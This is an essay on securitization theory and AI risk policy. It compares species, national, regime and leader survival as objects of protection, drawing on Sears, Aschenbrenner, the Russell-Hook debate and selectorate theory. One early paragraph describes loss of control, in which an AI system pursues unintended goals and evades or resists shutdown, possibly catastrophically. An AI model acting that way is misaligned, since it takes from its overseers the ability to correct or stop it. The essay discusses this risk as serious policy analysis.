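# Human survival, national survival and regime survival as objects of agreement on AI risk

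## What agreement on AI catastrophe is meant to protect

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use artificial intelligence (AI), and that no AI system should start a major military action by itself. Bessent counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

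The United States and China compete to build the most capable AI systems, but both governments say they want to guard against the dangers. Their shared interest in survival could mean the survival of the human species, of a country, or of the people and party now in power. The Shenzhen pledge fits all three. A rule that stops a machine from firing a weapon without a person's approval makes an accidental war less likely, and so protects the people who would die in it. It also protects a state from a war that its government never chose. And it helps ensure that an army fires only when its commander-in-chief wants it to, which matters a good deal to any ruler who doubts the loyalty of his forces.

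The public record does little to show which of these each side had in mind. None of the written statements from the talks contained the pledge, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "superintelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). By contrast, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, put their names to a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as A News reported in *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). In the Chinese account of the meeting, which Global Times (2026) relayed from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi asked for joint work against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control. That account does not mention military decisions. Trump told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he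 and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

Such statements usually refer to "human control" without specifying which humans should have it or how much. The phrase could mean control by a president, a general, a party committee or an electorate. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who approves a recommendation in a few seconds is "involved", in Bessent's word, but it is hard to see what his approval protects.

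### A threat, an object and a measure

Scholars of international relations can analyze statements of this kind using the idea of securitization, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute developed in the 1990s. Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to something's survival in order to justify extraordinary measures. In its simplest form, it has three parts: a threat, something the threat endangers, and a measure that the danger justifies. The scholars call the endangered thing the "referent object". LibreTexts' *The Basics of Securitisation Theory* defines this as the thing that needs protection. A plainer name is the "object of protection", meaning the thing whose survival a government aims to secure through its security policy.

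Securitization theory is more about how claims of danger are made and received than about how large the dangers are. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the Copenhagen School, gives the example of road accidents, which kill more people each year than terrorists do. Most societies accept the accidents as a fact of life, but since September 2001 governments have treated terrorism as a threat to survival and used it to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and wars. A speaker's claim is only an attempt, a "securitizing move", until an audience, whether the public or other members of the elite, accepts that the danger is real and that the measure is necessary. A definition by Buzan and Wæver, cited in Stritzel (2007), likewise requires that a political community come to share the understanding that something it values faces an existential threat.

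In his interview, Bessent described AI both as a danger from China and as a danger that the two countries had agreed to contain together. He said that American AI laboratories must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks. The object of protection here is presumably the United States, and the measure is the lead, which Washington also defends by limiting sales of advanced chips. Bessent added that the pledge on military decisions had nothing to do with this competition.

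An American legislator put the parts together differently in the same week. Her argument involves loss of control, which means AI systems acting in ways that no human can correct or stop. Developers train such systems on data rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule, so a system may come to pursue something that nobody intended. A sufficiently capable system might evade or resist attempts to shut it down, and in the extreme case this could kill everyone.

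Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay published on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. This is a judgement about what he can imagine, not an argument that control must fail. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Here the threat is the technology itself, whoever builds it, the object to be protected seems to be humanity, and the measure is a ban. It is so far only a securitizing move, since Congress has not accepted it.

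Governments may find Bessent's version easier to act on than Ansari's. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, a 1995 essay, Wæver observed that the field of security grew up around contests between wills, in which one state tries to force another to give up its sovereignty. Environmental damage fits this pattern badly because usually nobody intends it. Loss of control also fits badly because no foreign government wants it to happen, and officials trained to look for an adversary may keep looking for one.

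### Four things that might survive

**Species survival** is the continued existence of human beings, whoever governs them. Wæver doubted in 1995 that security had any clear meaning apart from the security of the state, but other writers have since tried to give it one. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, proposed a framework for security policy in which humankind is the thing to be protected. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, describes that approach as recognising humanity as a single group worthy of collective survival. These are proposals about what policy should protect, not evidence that any government has adopted them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, on wider definitions, of permanently losing humanity's potential.

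**National survival** is the continued existence of a state and its people as an independent political community. Wæver's test is whether the country survives as a sovereign state. By this test, a country can cease to exist even if all its citizens live.

**Regime survival** is the continued hold on power of a ruling party, group or system of rule. Ordinary talk of "the state" tends to hide it. Critical Legal Thinking notes that the usual object of protection is the state, and lists government, society and territory as its components. Communist Eastern Europe showed that these components do not always survive or fail together. Wæver describes how governments there tied "order" to the survival of the system and its elites. They feared their own populations, so they saw almost any contact between their societies and the West as a possible security matter. Western governments, which had more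 legitimacy at home, worried mainly about Soviet arms. When the Eastern regimes collapsed in 1989, Poland and Hungary carried on as states. East Germany lost its regime and then, in 1990, ceased to exist as a separate state, and its people became citizens of a united Germany.

**Leader survival** means that one person stays in office. A leader can lose office while the regime survives. Wæver recounts that in earlier Eastern European crises, the elite sacrificed the old leader, and a new one won back the elite's support by calling for the restoration of order. Selectorate theory starts from leader survival and explains rulers' choices by the group whose support keeps them in office.

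The same distinctions apply to elected governments, but "regime survival" in a democracy can mean the survival of either the constitutional order or the incumbents. In a one-party state, the party and the system of rule are nearly the same thing, so they fall together, whereas in the United States a party can lose power while the constitution stays unchanged. The Republican Party's setbacks in the midterm elections just before the Shenzhen meeting changed neither Trump's office nor the system of rule. A president who bends the constitution to stay in office protects the incumbents at the expense of the constitutional order, so any claim about regime survival in a democracy has to specify which of the two it refers to.

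### Object, motive and threat

The object of protection is different from the motive for protecting it. A president may order shelters for the whole population because he cares about the people, because he needs people to rule, or because he faces an election next year. The object is the population in every case, but the motive affects how long the policy will last. A president who wants votes has no reason to keep building shelters once they stop winning him votes. An official may also defend the ruling party unselfishly, because he sincerely believes the country would fall apart without it. His motive is then patriotic, but the object is the regime. An agreement could therefore protect the whole species even if rulers' only motive was fear for their own positions.

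How dangerous AI is and what to protect from it are also separate questions. VOA quotes Trump calling AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", while Ansari wants to ban its most advanced form. They might care equally about the survival of Americans, and of everyone else, but disagree about how dangerous the technology is. So one cannot infer a government's object from the measures it supports. Two governments may also back the same measure to protect different things, and the Shenzhen pledge could easily be an example.

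Wæver holds that something becomes a security problem when elites declare it to be one, and he rejects the common complaint that elites dress up their own interests as national security. He thinks the complaint assumes a true security of "the people" that can be defined without reference to elites, and that every attempt to define one has failed. One can still ask which outcomes a government would accept and which it would go to great lengths to avoid, even if it may seem pointless, if he is right, to ask what a ruler really protects behind the words. This more modest question has an answer whether or not "true" security exists, and a government's conduct gives evidence about it that official language does not.

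### Four outcomes

The differences are easiest to see in outcomes that pull the objects apart.

| Outcome | Species survival | National survival | Regime survival | Leader survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | No | No | No | No |
| A foreign power conquers a country, and its people live | Yes | No | Usually not | Usually not |
| A ruling party falls, and the country prospers | Yes | Yes | No | Usually not |
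| A ruler keeps power after most of the population has died | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |

A regime may outlive its country's independence if a conqueror keeps the local rulers on as dependants. A leader may also leave a party that is losing power and stay in office under a different political label. In the table's last row, the state might still have a flag, a border and a government, but national survival as defined above includes the people, and most of them are dead. Some would also dispute the "yes" under species survival in that row, because the wider definitions would still count the outcome as an existential catastrophe if the survivors could never rebuild.

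A government that cared only about the survival of the species would find the last three outcomes equally acceptable, however terrible some of them are on other grounds. One that cared only about the nation would be indifferent to the fall of the ruling party and would consider conquest as bad as extinction. One that cared only about the regime would rather stay in power in a country where most people had died than lose power in a thriving one. No real government is likely to care about only one of these objects, and most people in power presumably care about all four to some degree. The table only illustrates what a difference in emphasis would mean, but it also shows that everyone has a reason to avoid the outcome in which everyone dies.

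Governments can only choose policies, and each policy makes some of these outcomes more likely and others less. For example, a treaty might lower the risk of extinction by admitting foreign inspectors to data centres, the buildings that house the computers on which AI runs. But the ruling party of a country asked to sign might fear what the inspectors could learn about how it watches its own citizens. A government concerned only with human survival would sign at once. The ruling party would have to weigh a smaller chance of dying with everyone else against a larger chance of losing power.

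This raises the questions of whether governments actually differ in what they want to protect or only talk about it differently, and whether a difference would change what they will sign. Governments that differ may still sign the same agreement. The communist governments of Eastern Europe worried about their hold on power and Western governments worried about Soviet arms, yet both signed the Helsinki Accords of 1975, which covered human rights as well as security. On Wæver's reading, much of the East-West dialogue of the 1970s and 1980s was then about how far the Eastern regimes could keep using security as a reason to restrict contact with the West.

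## Survival of the species and survival of the nation

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, thought governments were protecting the wrong thing, and in 2020 he proposed a framework for protecting humankind, which he called "existential security". He contrasted it with the two existing frameworks, national security and human security. Human security, which United Nations agencies promoted in the 1990s, means protecting individuals from dangers such as hunger, disease and violence. Sears thought both existing frameworks had serious limitations against human-made threats to civilization or the species, and that national security thinking could make those threats worse.

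A government that wants to protect its country looks for allies and for weapons that will deter an attack. If the weapons are nuclear, each country that acquires them may become harder to invade, but their arsenals together create a new danger to everyone. The concept of human security focuses on harms that people already suffer, so it gives little guidance on a disaster that has never happened and could happen only once.

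### Extinction, collapse and lost potential

"Protecting humanity" can mean preventing several different disasters. Sears included any human-made threat that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk, which covers the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined it more briefly as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

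Suppose a war killed 99 of every 100 people. About 80 million would remain, roughly the population of Germany, so humanity would not be extinct. Sears would still count the war as existential, because civilization would have collapsed. For Bostrom and Ord, the answer would depend on what the survivors could do next. If their descendants rebuilt everything within a thousand years, the war would be the worst event in history but not an existential catastrophe. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe by their definitions even if it killed nobody and the cities and factories kept running.

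Bostrom's wording, unlike Ord's, also leaves unclear whether it would be a catastrophe if machines replaced human beings and then flourished, because it refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth. Most governments presumably would consider that replacement a catastrophe.

Preventing human extinction, the collapse of civilization and permanent tyranny requires different policies. A stocked refuge on a remote island might save the species from a war or a plague, but it would do almost nothing for the country that paid for it. Grain reserves might keep a civilization from collapsing after a disaster that would not have killed everyone. Neither would stop a permanent tyranny, and a tyrant might find both useful. Two governments could therefore agree to prevent "existential risk" but disagree about which policies that requires.

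Writers on nuclear war are divided in the same way. Deudney (2024) treats a nuclear war as a certain catastrophe for civilization and, if it were large enough, a possible cause of extinction. Lewis-Jones includes the survival of advanced civilization in what existential security must protect. He relies on Baum and colleagues, who judged in 2019 that the survivors of a global collapse would be unlikely to recover advanced civilization. If they are right, collapse and lost potential are nearly the same in practice. But their judgement is hard to test because past collapses were regional, and nearby societies kept their crops, tools and books.

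### Why great powers fail to act for humanity

Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, give two reasons why claims about security tend to concern states and similar groups. Such groups can easily present each other as threats, and a speaker who wants to protect all of humanity has trouble finding an audience. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, draw a related point from Buzan and Wæver, that a clearly defined outsider may strengthen a group's sense of identity. Humanity as a whole has no such outsider, unless the danger itself counts as one.

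Buzan and Wæver used "macrosecuritization" for security claims on a scale above the single state. Such claims need not cover humanity as a whole. During the Cold War, each side claimed to defend a way of life that many countries shared. These claims gave dozens of local conflicts a common framing, but they set one bloc of countries against another.

Sears asked why appeals on behalf of all humanity so often fail. He answered in his doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto, which he defended in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023). In his theory, the process begins when somebody with a reasonable claim to authority, often a group of scientists, warns that a danger threatens all of humanity and proposes an extraordinary measure against it. No world government exists to accept or reject the proposal, so the great powers decide. Sears defined a great power as a state that could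 destroy humanity, and Belfield (2023) reports in *Nathan Sears* that he identified three: the United States, Russia and China.

Inside each great power, the warning competes with another view of the threat. What Sears calls "humanity securitization" means protecting humankind from the technology itself through restraint by all states. "National securitization" means protecting the nation from a rival by getting the technology first. Both views can start from the same facts about the technology.

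Sears names three conditions that decide which story prevails. The first is the stability of the distribution of power among states, presumably because a government that expects a rival to overtake it has more to fear from accepting limits on its actions. The second is the power and interests of the domestic groups that try to persuade the state, such as scientists, armed forces and companies. The third is what political leaders believe about the threats they face. If these conditions favour the humanity story among the great powers, a consensus becomes possible, though Sears does not treat it as certain. If they favour the national story, states fear their rivals more than the danger and do too little to remove it. Sears calls this "macrosecuritization failure".

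The theory risks being circular. A historian who judges which story prevailed by looking at what the great powers did will always find that the national story prevailed wherever they failed to act. The theory is informative only if historians can establish from speeches, memoranda and minutes what leaders were trying to protect before the outcome was known.

### Atomic energy, biological weapons and AI

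Sears studied atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards.

The atomic case fits his theory best. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, and some wanted a world government. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations as a choice "between the quick and the dead". Under it, the United States would have kept its bombs until international controls were in place, but the Soviet Union refused to stop building its own until the Americans had given theirs up. The article *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work and returns to these events. The author's summary, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, describes President Harry Truman as only half persuaded of the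 need for control and says that Stalin seems never to have considered it.

However, the failure of the Baruch plan does not by itself show that either leader ranked his nation above the species. Two leaders who cared most about humanity could have reached the same deadlock if each suspected the other of cheating. Each might have thought that everybody would be in more danger if only the other side had the bomb. The argument therefore has to rest mainly on evidence about what Truman and Stalin believed, and there is much less of it for Stalin.

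The Biological Weapons Convention is the case that Sears counts as a success, but Belfield doubts that it was one, since the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are more favourable, saying that the United States gave up its programme to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and that this lowered the absolute risk of a biological attack. It may have lowered the risk from most countries, but it is hard to believe that it lowered the risk from the Soviet programme.

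The other difficulty is that national motives may explain much of the success in Sears's own example. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, states first dismantled their programmes because of national security calculations and only later negotiated a treaty. A defender of Sears could reply that appeals to humanity's survival were still needed to turn separate national decisions into a common ban. This is possible, but it is a weaker claim than saying that national securitization leads to failure.

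The AI case begins in 2014, when Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*, and Sears had to leave the case unfinished. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells later labelled passages by theme in 25 texts on AI by American government bodies, technical organisations and news media, and compared how often each theme appeared. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created to advise it and the president, military themes made up 10.67% of the labels and regulation 3.34%. The commission mentioned China 696 times. In President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, military themes made up 1.60% of the labels and regulation 20.32%.

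Most of the technical organisations spoke of humanity instead. For example, the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Sears would have expected roughly this split, in which experts speak for the species and security officials for the nation. But the texts are few and all concern American debate, and the share of a document devoted to regulation doesn't show what its authors would give up in a negotiation with China.

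Three cases can show that a mechanism is possible and how it might work in detail. They can also refute a sweeping claim, such as that great powers never agree on anything in the name of humanity. They cannot show how often each story prevails or how much each of the three conditions matters, because three cases are too few to separate the effects of three conditions. Nuclear and biological weapons also differ in ways unrelated to the stories. Generals found nuclear weapons extremely useful for deterrence but had more doubts about germs, which are slow and may infect one's own side, so perhaps states simply give up the weapons they want least. The dissertation does set its case studies beside a wider survey of about ten issues, including the ozone hole and nuclear winter, and Belfield would have added the limits on anti-ballistic missiles. More such cases would help, especially if historians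 chose them without knowing how they would bear on the theory.

### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry object to the starting point of this approach, which is naming humanity as the thing in need of protection. Whoever claims to speak for humanity also gets to decide what it is and what its safety requires. In the past, people who spoke of humanity excluded others from it by classing them with nature as "savages". Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would now present the interests of the strongest states as those of the species.

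Hobson and Corry add that these dangers are mostly risks rather than threats in the older sense. A threat is direct and looming, like an army at the border, and the emergency ends when the army withdraws. A risk is a condition that might someday lead to harm, so emergency powers against it have no obvious end. Their main example is Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis". Bostrom considered a future in which easily available technology lets small groups devastate civilization, and Hobson and Corry read his response as leading to surveillance of the entire planet.

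Sears had seen part of this problem himself. Belfield quotes their 2020 correspondence, in which Sears asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his own work obscured differences between communities. He thought the subject needed a truly global discussion.

A defender of Sears can go further and argue that extinction is the one disaster for which nobody has to settle who counts as human, since everyone dies, including people the powerful did not count as fully human. The objection also applies to every rival object. The powerful define "the nation" too, and people have suffered greatly for being excluded from it, but scholars have not usually concluded that no nation should defend itself.

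These replies work well for extinction but badly for lost potential, because people who disagree about religion, politics and the good life will also disagree about what humanity's potential is, and the strongest among them will be tempted to impose their own answer. The replies also leave open who should bear the burden of protection. Baruch appealed to common survival, but his plan would have left the United States as the only country with the bomb during the transition. Stalin could see this even if he fully accepted the danger of nuclear war.

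### How a gamble becomes permanent

Sears's theory is mainly about what happens when a warning arrives, while *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* is about why states keep a dangerous technology after recognising the danger. It begins with the Collingridge dilemma, a familiar problem in the study of technology. While a technology is new, people could still stop it fairly easily, but they disagree about how dangerous it is. By the time they agree, armies, industries and alliances depend on it.

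The article's other explanation concerns low probabilities. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but would make the next one far worse. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence has a constant 1% chance of failing catastrophically each year. A leader who serves for four years then faces a risk of about 4% while in office, but over a century the risk is about 63%. The leader may accept the 4% risk in order to avoid ordinary wars, and each successor can make the same calculation. The article argues that the living thus get most of the benefits and pass most of the expected harm on to other countries and future generations.

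Ordinary citizens do not seem to calculate so coldly. In surveys the author cites, many Americans and Russians gave nuclear war a sizeable chance of killing them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and colleagues suggested in 1986 that people saw it as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, found something similar among policymakers in their cases of nuclear weapons and climate change. Officials in a world of separate states were inclined to "eternalize" such threats, which presumably means treating them as permanent.

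This explanation complicates the contrast between species and nation. A nuclear war would probably destroy the nation too, so a government that wanted its nation to last for centuries should also reject the gamble. A short time horizon makes the gamble attractive. A government may say that it puts the nation first and still neglect the nation's survival beyond the next election or succession.

Lewis-Jones says that nuclear deterrence assumes the state will survive while tacitly accepting a risk of mutual destruction. In another paper, *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, he concludes that an appeal to humanity can succeed only if it overwhelms the established case for deterrence. He does not think this is likely while the great powers are rivals.

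Whether AI could become locked in like this depends on what kind of danger it is. Many writers see superintelligence as a danger that has to be overcome only once. In their view, the worst is over if developers can make such systems pursue the goals that people intend, which researchers call alignment. The lock-in article questions this because alignment may take long, messy work and a solution may not last. In that case, each new system could carry a small chance of disaster and a large reward for whoever builds it, and leaders would face the nuclear gamble again. This is a conjecture about a technology that does not yet exist, but it does not depend on any leader wanting to take large risks.

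### The case for putting the nation first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued forcefully for the national view in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), writing that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that, formally, he wants to protect "the free world" and not just the United States, which he treats as its representative, with China as the chief threat.

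His argument is roughly that AI systems far more capable than people may arrive within years, and that the state that first controls them will gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. If a dictatorship wins, it may be able to impose its rule on everyone else. If the race is close, neither side can be careful without risking defeat. But if the United States has a comfortable lead, it can slow down at the dangerous moment and use the extra time for safety. He therefore thinks the United States should guard its secrets, build quickly and bring the work under government direction, and he sees national victory as the best protection the species is likely to get.

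Putting the nation first has a strength even if one does not accept all of this. States have budgets, inspectors, courts and armies, which humanity as a whole lacks. Lewis-Jones, who wants existential security to replace the present order, concedes that it will fail unless states come to see it as part of their own national security. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, makes the same link for AI. He thinks that a technology no one could control would strip every state of its sovereignty and might also extinguish humanity, so all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence.

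Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give examples of policies that would serve both objects. A government that fears a terrorist attack on its own cities might require AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which would also make the rest of the world a little safer from engineered diseases. Washington might order companies to protect their model weights, the numbers a system learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy the system. An order meant to keep the weights from China would also keep them from criminals. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effects of securitization depend less on the object a government names than on how the government describes the threat and responds to it.

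If this is right, Sears put too much weight on whose survival a government wants to protect. A government that protects only its own nation may behave much as he hoped a defender of humanity would, provided it fears the technology more than it fears its rival.

Aschenbrenner mostly fears China. A critic who applied Sears's theory to his essay in 2024 counted 31 mentions of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to a danger that AI itself posed to humanity, and three described a race with China. These counts measure the essay's emphasis but can't establish whether it is misplaced.

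Aschenbrenner wants the United States to treat AI as a struggle for survival until it is well ahead, and then to become cautious and use its lead to work on safety. The critic's better argument is that a government that has spent years telling itself that it must win or perish may not be able to stop racing. It may not recognise its lead, because a security establishment can easily think that it is in a race when it is ahead, or alone. American scientists went on building the atomic bomb after the German bomb project had failed, and in the late 1950s American officials believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist.

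If superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence, as Aschenbrenner claims, then a nuclear-armed rival that sees it coming has a strong reason to attack before it is finished. A larger prize for the winner therefore makes the race more dangerous for everyone, including the winner's own population. The critic thinks this danger could also give both sides a reason to agree not to build the technology, and complains that Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause in a few words. Aschenbrenner's reasoning is also partly circular, since he rejects a pause because the nation must win, and argues for racing partly because a pause is impossible.

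None of this proves that restraint would work. If China would race whatever the United States did, and could hide it, then American restraint might produce the outcome Aschenbrenner fears and would do little to reduce the risk of extinction. The disagreement depends largely on whether a rival's restraint can be verified, and in the summer of 2024 neither side had much evidence about that.

### Russell and Hook in 1958

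In 1958, the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook debated a similar choice in the American magazine *The New Leader*, though theirs concerned the Soviet Union and the hydrogen bomb rather than China and superintelligence. Russell was the best-known British campaigner against nuclear weapons. The History News Network describes Hook, who taught at New York University, as a former Marxist who had become a major critic of communism. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 6733* (2004) lists an April 1958 letter that the magazine sent Russell with Hook's article "Foreign Policy for Survival".

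Russell held that Communist domination was preferable to nuclear war if it came to a choice. Christianity Today, which was hostile to him, took this summary from a report in *Time* in February 1958. He did not regard domination as good, and he hoped to avoid the choice. *Bertrand Russell on Negotiations* (1958), a reader's letter in The New Republic, recounts that Russell urged the American and Soviet leaders to hold a summit meeting and then proposed ending the production of nuclear weapons, by Britain alone if necessary.

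Hook rejected both Russell's answer and the choice itself. A few years later, Hook (1962) called it "patently absurd" to think that nuclear war and surrender were the only alternatives. He thought the balance of terror might last until both sides accepted disarmament with proper controls. He also warned that surrender might not ensure survival, because the West could end up "both Red and Dead". People could not count on winning back their freedom after surrendering either, Hook argued, because a Communist government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered a resistance movement. People would then give up the resisters for the same reason they had agreed to disarm.

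Simple arithmetic shows where the two men disagreed. Suppose life in freedom has a value of 1, extinction has a value of 0, and life under foreign domination has a value *d* from 0 to 1. Resistance has a probability *p* of ending in extinction, and surrender has a probability *r*. If resistance otherwise preserves freedom, its expected value is 1 − *p*, and the expected value of surrender is (1 − *r*) × *d*. Someone who cares only about the survival of the species sets *d* at 1, because people are alive either way, and will resist only if *p* is smaller than *r*. Someone who thinks domination is half as good as freedom, and that surrender carries no risk of extinction, should resist if *p* is below 50%.

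Few people would go as far as that. One reason is that domination, unlike extinction, may end. If a tyranny lasts a century and humanity then lives in freedom for thousands of years, *d* is close to 1 for anyone who counts those later generations, and freedom today justifies only a tiny risk of extinction. Hook's point about resistance therefore matters, because if a modern tyranny with nuclear weapons could make itself permanent, later generations would lose a great deal from surrender too. Most of his other points also fit the formula. "Both Red and Dead" means that *r* is not zero, and his complaint about "macabre death mongering" is, in effect, that his opponents had exaggerated *p*.

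His appeal to the war against Hitler does not fit so well. If it was right to resist Hitler, Hook asked, why would it be wicked to resist Communism? He acknowledged the possible answer that those who fought Hitler expected the free world to survive, but he doubted that this expectation had become unreasonable. The two cases also differ in whose lives are at risk. The soldiers who fought Hitler risked their own lives, and their governments risked the lives of their own citizens and the enemy's. A war that might end the species also risks the lives of people in countries outside the conflict, such as Brazil, and of everyone who would have been born later. A nation may perhaps choose to die for its freedom, but it is much harder to see what entitles it to make that choice for others.

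Hook's own aim does not fit easily under national survival either. A Communist America that governed itself, rather than taking direction from the Soviet Union, would have kept its independence, its people and its borders, so the nation would have survived. Hook would hardly have been content with that, because much of what he wanted to save was a free system of government.

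## Survival of a regime

A regime, in the neutral sense, is a system of rule, and the free system of government that Sidney Hook wanted to save in 1958 was one. People may defend a regime because they believe in it, as Hook did, or because they owe their positions to it, and outsiders usually cannot tell which. Many political scientists therefore set belief aside and ask what a leader would do if he mainly wanted to stay in power.

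### Selectorate theory

Selectorate theory is the best-known account of how leaders stay in power. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed it in their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, an earlier article by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), contains the core of the model. The model assumes that all leaders want to hold office, because they need it to achieve any other goal, whether that is ending poverty or enriching themselves.

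The model describes each political system with two numbers. The selectorate, *S*, is the number of people who have an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the smallest number of them whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and *W* depends on the electoral rules. In a one-party state, the selectorate may be all the party's members, or only those with enough rank to install or remove leaders. The winning coalition may be a small group of generals and party chiefs.

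A leader can spend money on public goods that benefit everyone, such as national defence and the rule of law, or on private goods that he gives only to chosen people, such as bribes and state-granted monopolies. He keeps whatever he does not spend. To replace him, a challenger has to lure away enough of his supporters to leave him with fewer than *W*, and gather at least *W* supporters of his own.

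Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of a leader with $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to every member of society. If he needs only ten supporters, he can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the money. If he needs 100, he can give each of them only $10, and they will prefer the public good. By the same arithmetic, the switch comes at 50 supporters. Two leaders may therefore spend the money differently because they need different numbers of supporters, even if they have the same character.

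The size of the selectorate affects supporters' loyalty. A supporter who helps a challenger into power can't be sure of his place afterwards, since the new leader may prefer other people. In the model, his chance of keeping a place is *W* divided by *S*. If a dictator needs 1,000 supporters out of a party of 100,000, the chance is 1%. If an elected leader needs 10 million votes out of 20 million, it is 50%. The dictator's supporters therefore risk far more by deserting him, so he can keep them loyal while spending less on the private rewards that a small *W* makes attractive to him.

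Safety from catastrophe is largely a public good, because a government that stops an engineered virus from escaping protects its opponents as well as its supporters. Suppose, for illustration, that the government of a country of 10 million people has $1 billion to spare. It could spend the money on a programme that cuts everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by one percentage point, which each person values at $10,000. A ruler who needs 1,000 supporters could instead give each of them $1 million, but one who needs a million supporters could give each of them only $1,000, much less than the programme is worth to them. The ruler who needs only 1,000 supporters therefore hands out the money, although the programme would be worth $100 billion to the population.

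His supporters care about their own survival, and they would choose the programme if each of them valued it at more than $1 million. Some very rich people might, and many people might if it removed a much larger risk. But a ruler may be able to protect his supporters separately, for example with private shelters and doctors. Safety is then partly a private good, and he has even less reason to provide it for everyone.

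### What disasters do to rulers

Natural disasters are a rough test of these ideas. In *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, Quiroz Flores and Smith (2012) examined how disasters and their death tolls affected protests and leaders' time in office. In countries where leaders need large coalitions to stay in power, such as democracies, a high death toll led to more protests and shortened the leader's time in office, but a disaster had little effect by itself. In countries with small coalitions, disasters led to protests and made the leader more likely to fall, and the number of deaths made little difference.

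Quiroz Flores and Smith suggest that this is because disasters often crowd angry people into camps, where they can organise more easily, and may damage the state's means of repression. If they are right, an autocrat has good reason to fear a disaster, but this fear gives him more reason to guard the camps than to save lives.

Autocrats can behave differently when their own supporters are in danger. Quiroz Flores (2015) compared how many sea-level stations countries had installed, which he used as a minimum measure of protection against ocean disasters. Leaders with large coalitions installed more, but leaders of all kinds installed more where the capital was close to the coast and members of the ruling coalition would be exposed. A country with a coastal capital may have other reasons to measure the sea, such as a busy port. Still, the finding fits the theory, because a ruler who cannot protect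 his supporters separately may have to protect other people too.

### Elected leaders

An elected leader needs more supporters than a dictator does, but often far fewer than half of the people he governs. *Building Blocks of Politics*, a guide to the theory on the online forum LessWrong, quotes an estimate by the theory's authors for parliamentary systems in which the candidate with the most votes wins each seat. With two parties, a prime minister needs about half of the legislators, and each legislator needs about half of the voters in one district. The support of a quarter of the voters can therefore be enough, if they live in the right districts.

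American presidents decide whether to declare a disaster, and Quiroz Flores and Smith review research that found more declarations in states that mattered more in elections. Presidents also respond to need, but they have less to gain in an election from helping flood victims in a politically safe state than in a contested one.

Elected leaders also have weak incentives to prevent disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results across 3,141 American counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but, on average, did not respond to preparedness spending. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle, and about $15 in the long run.

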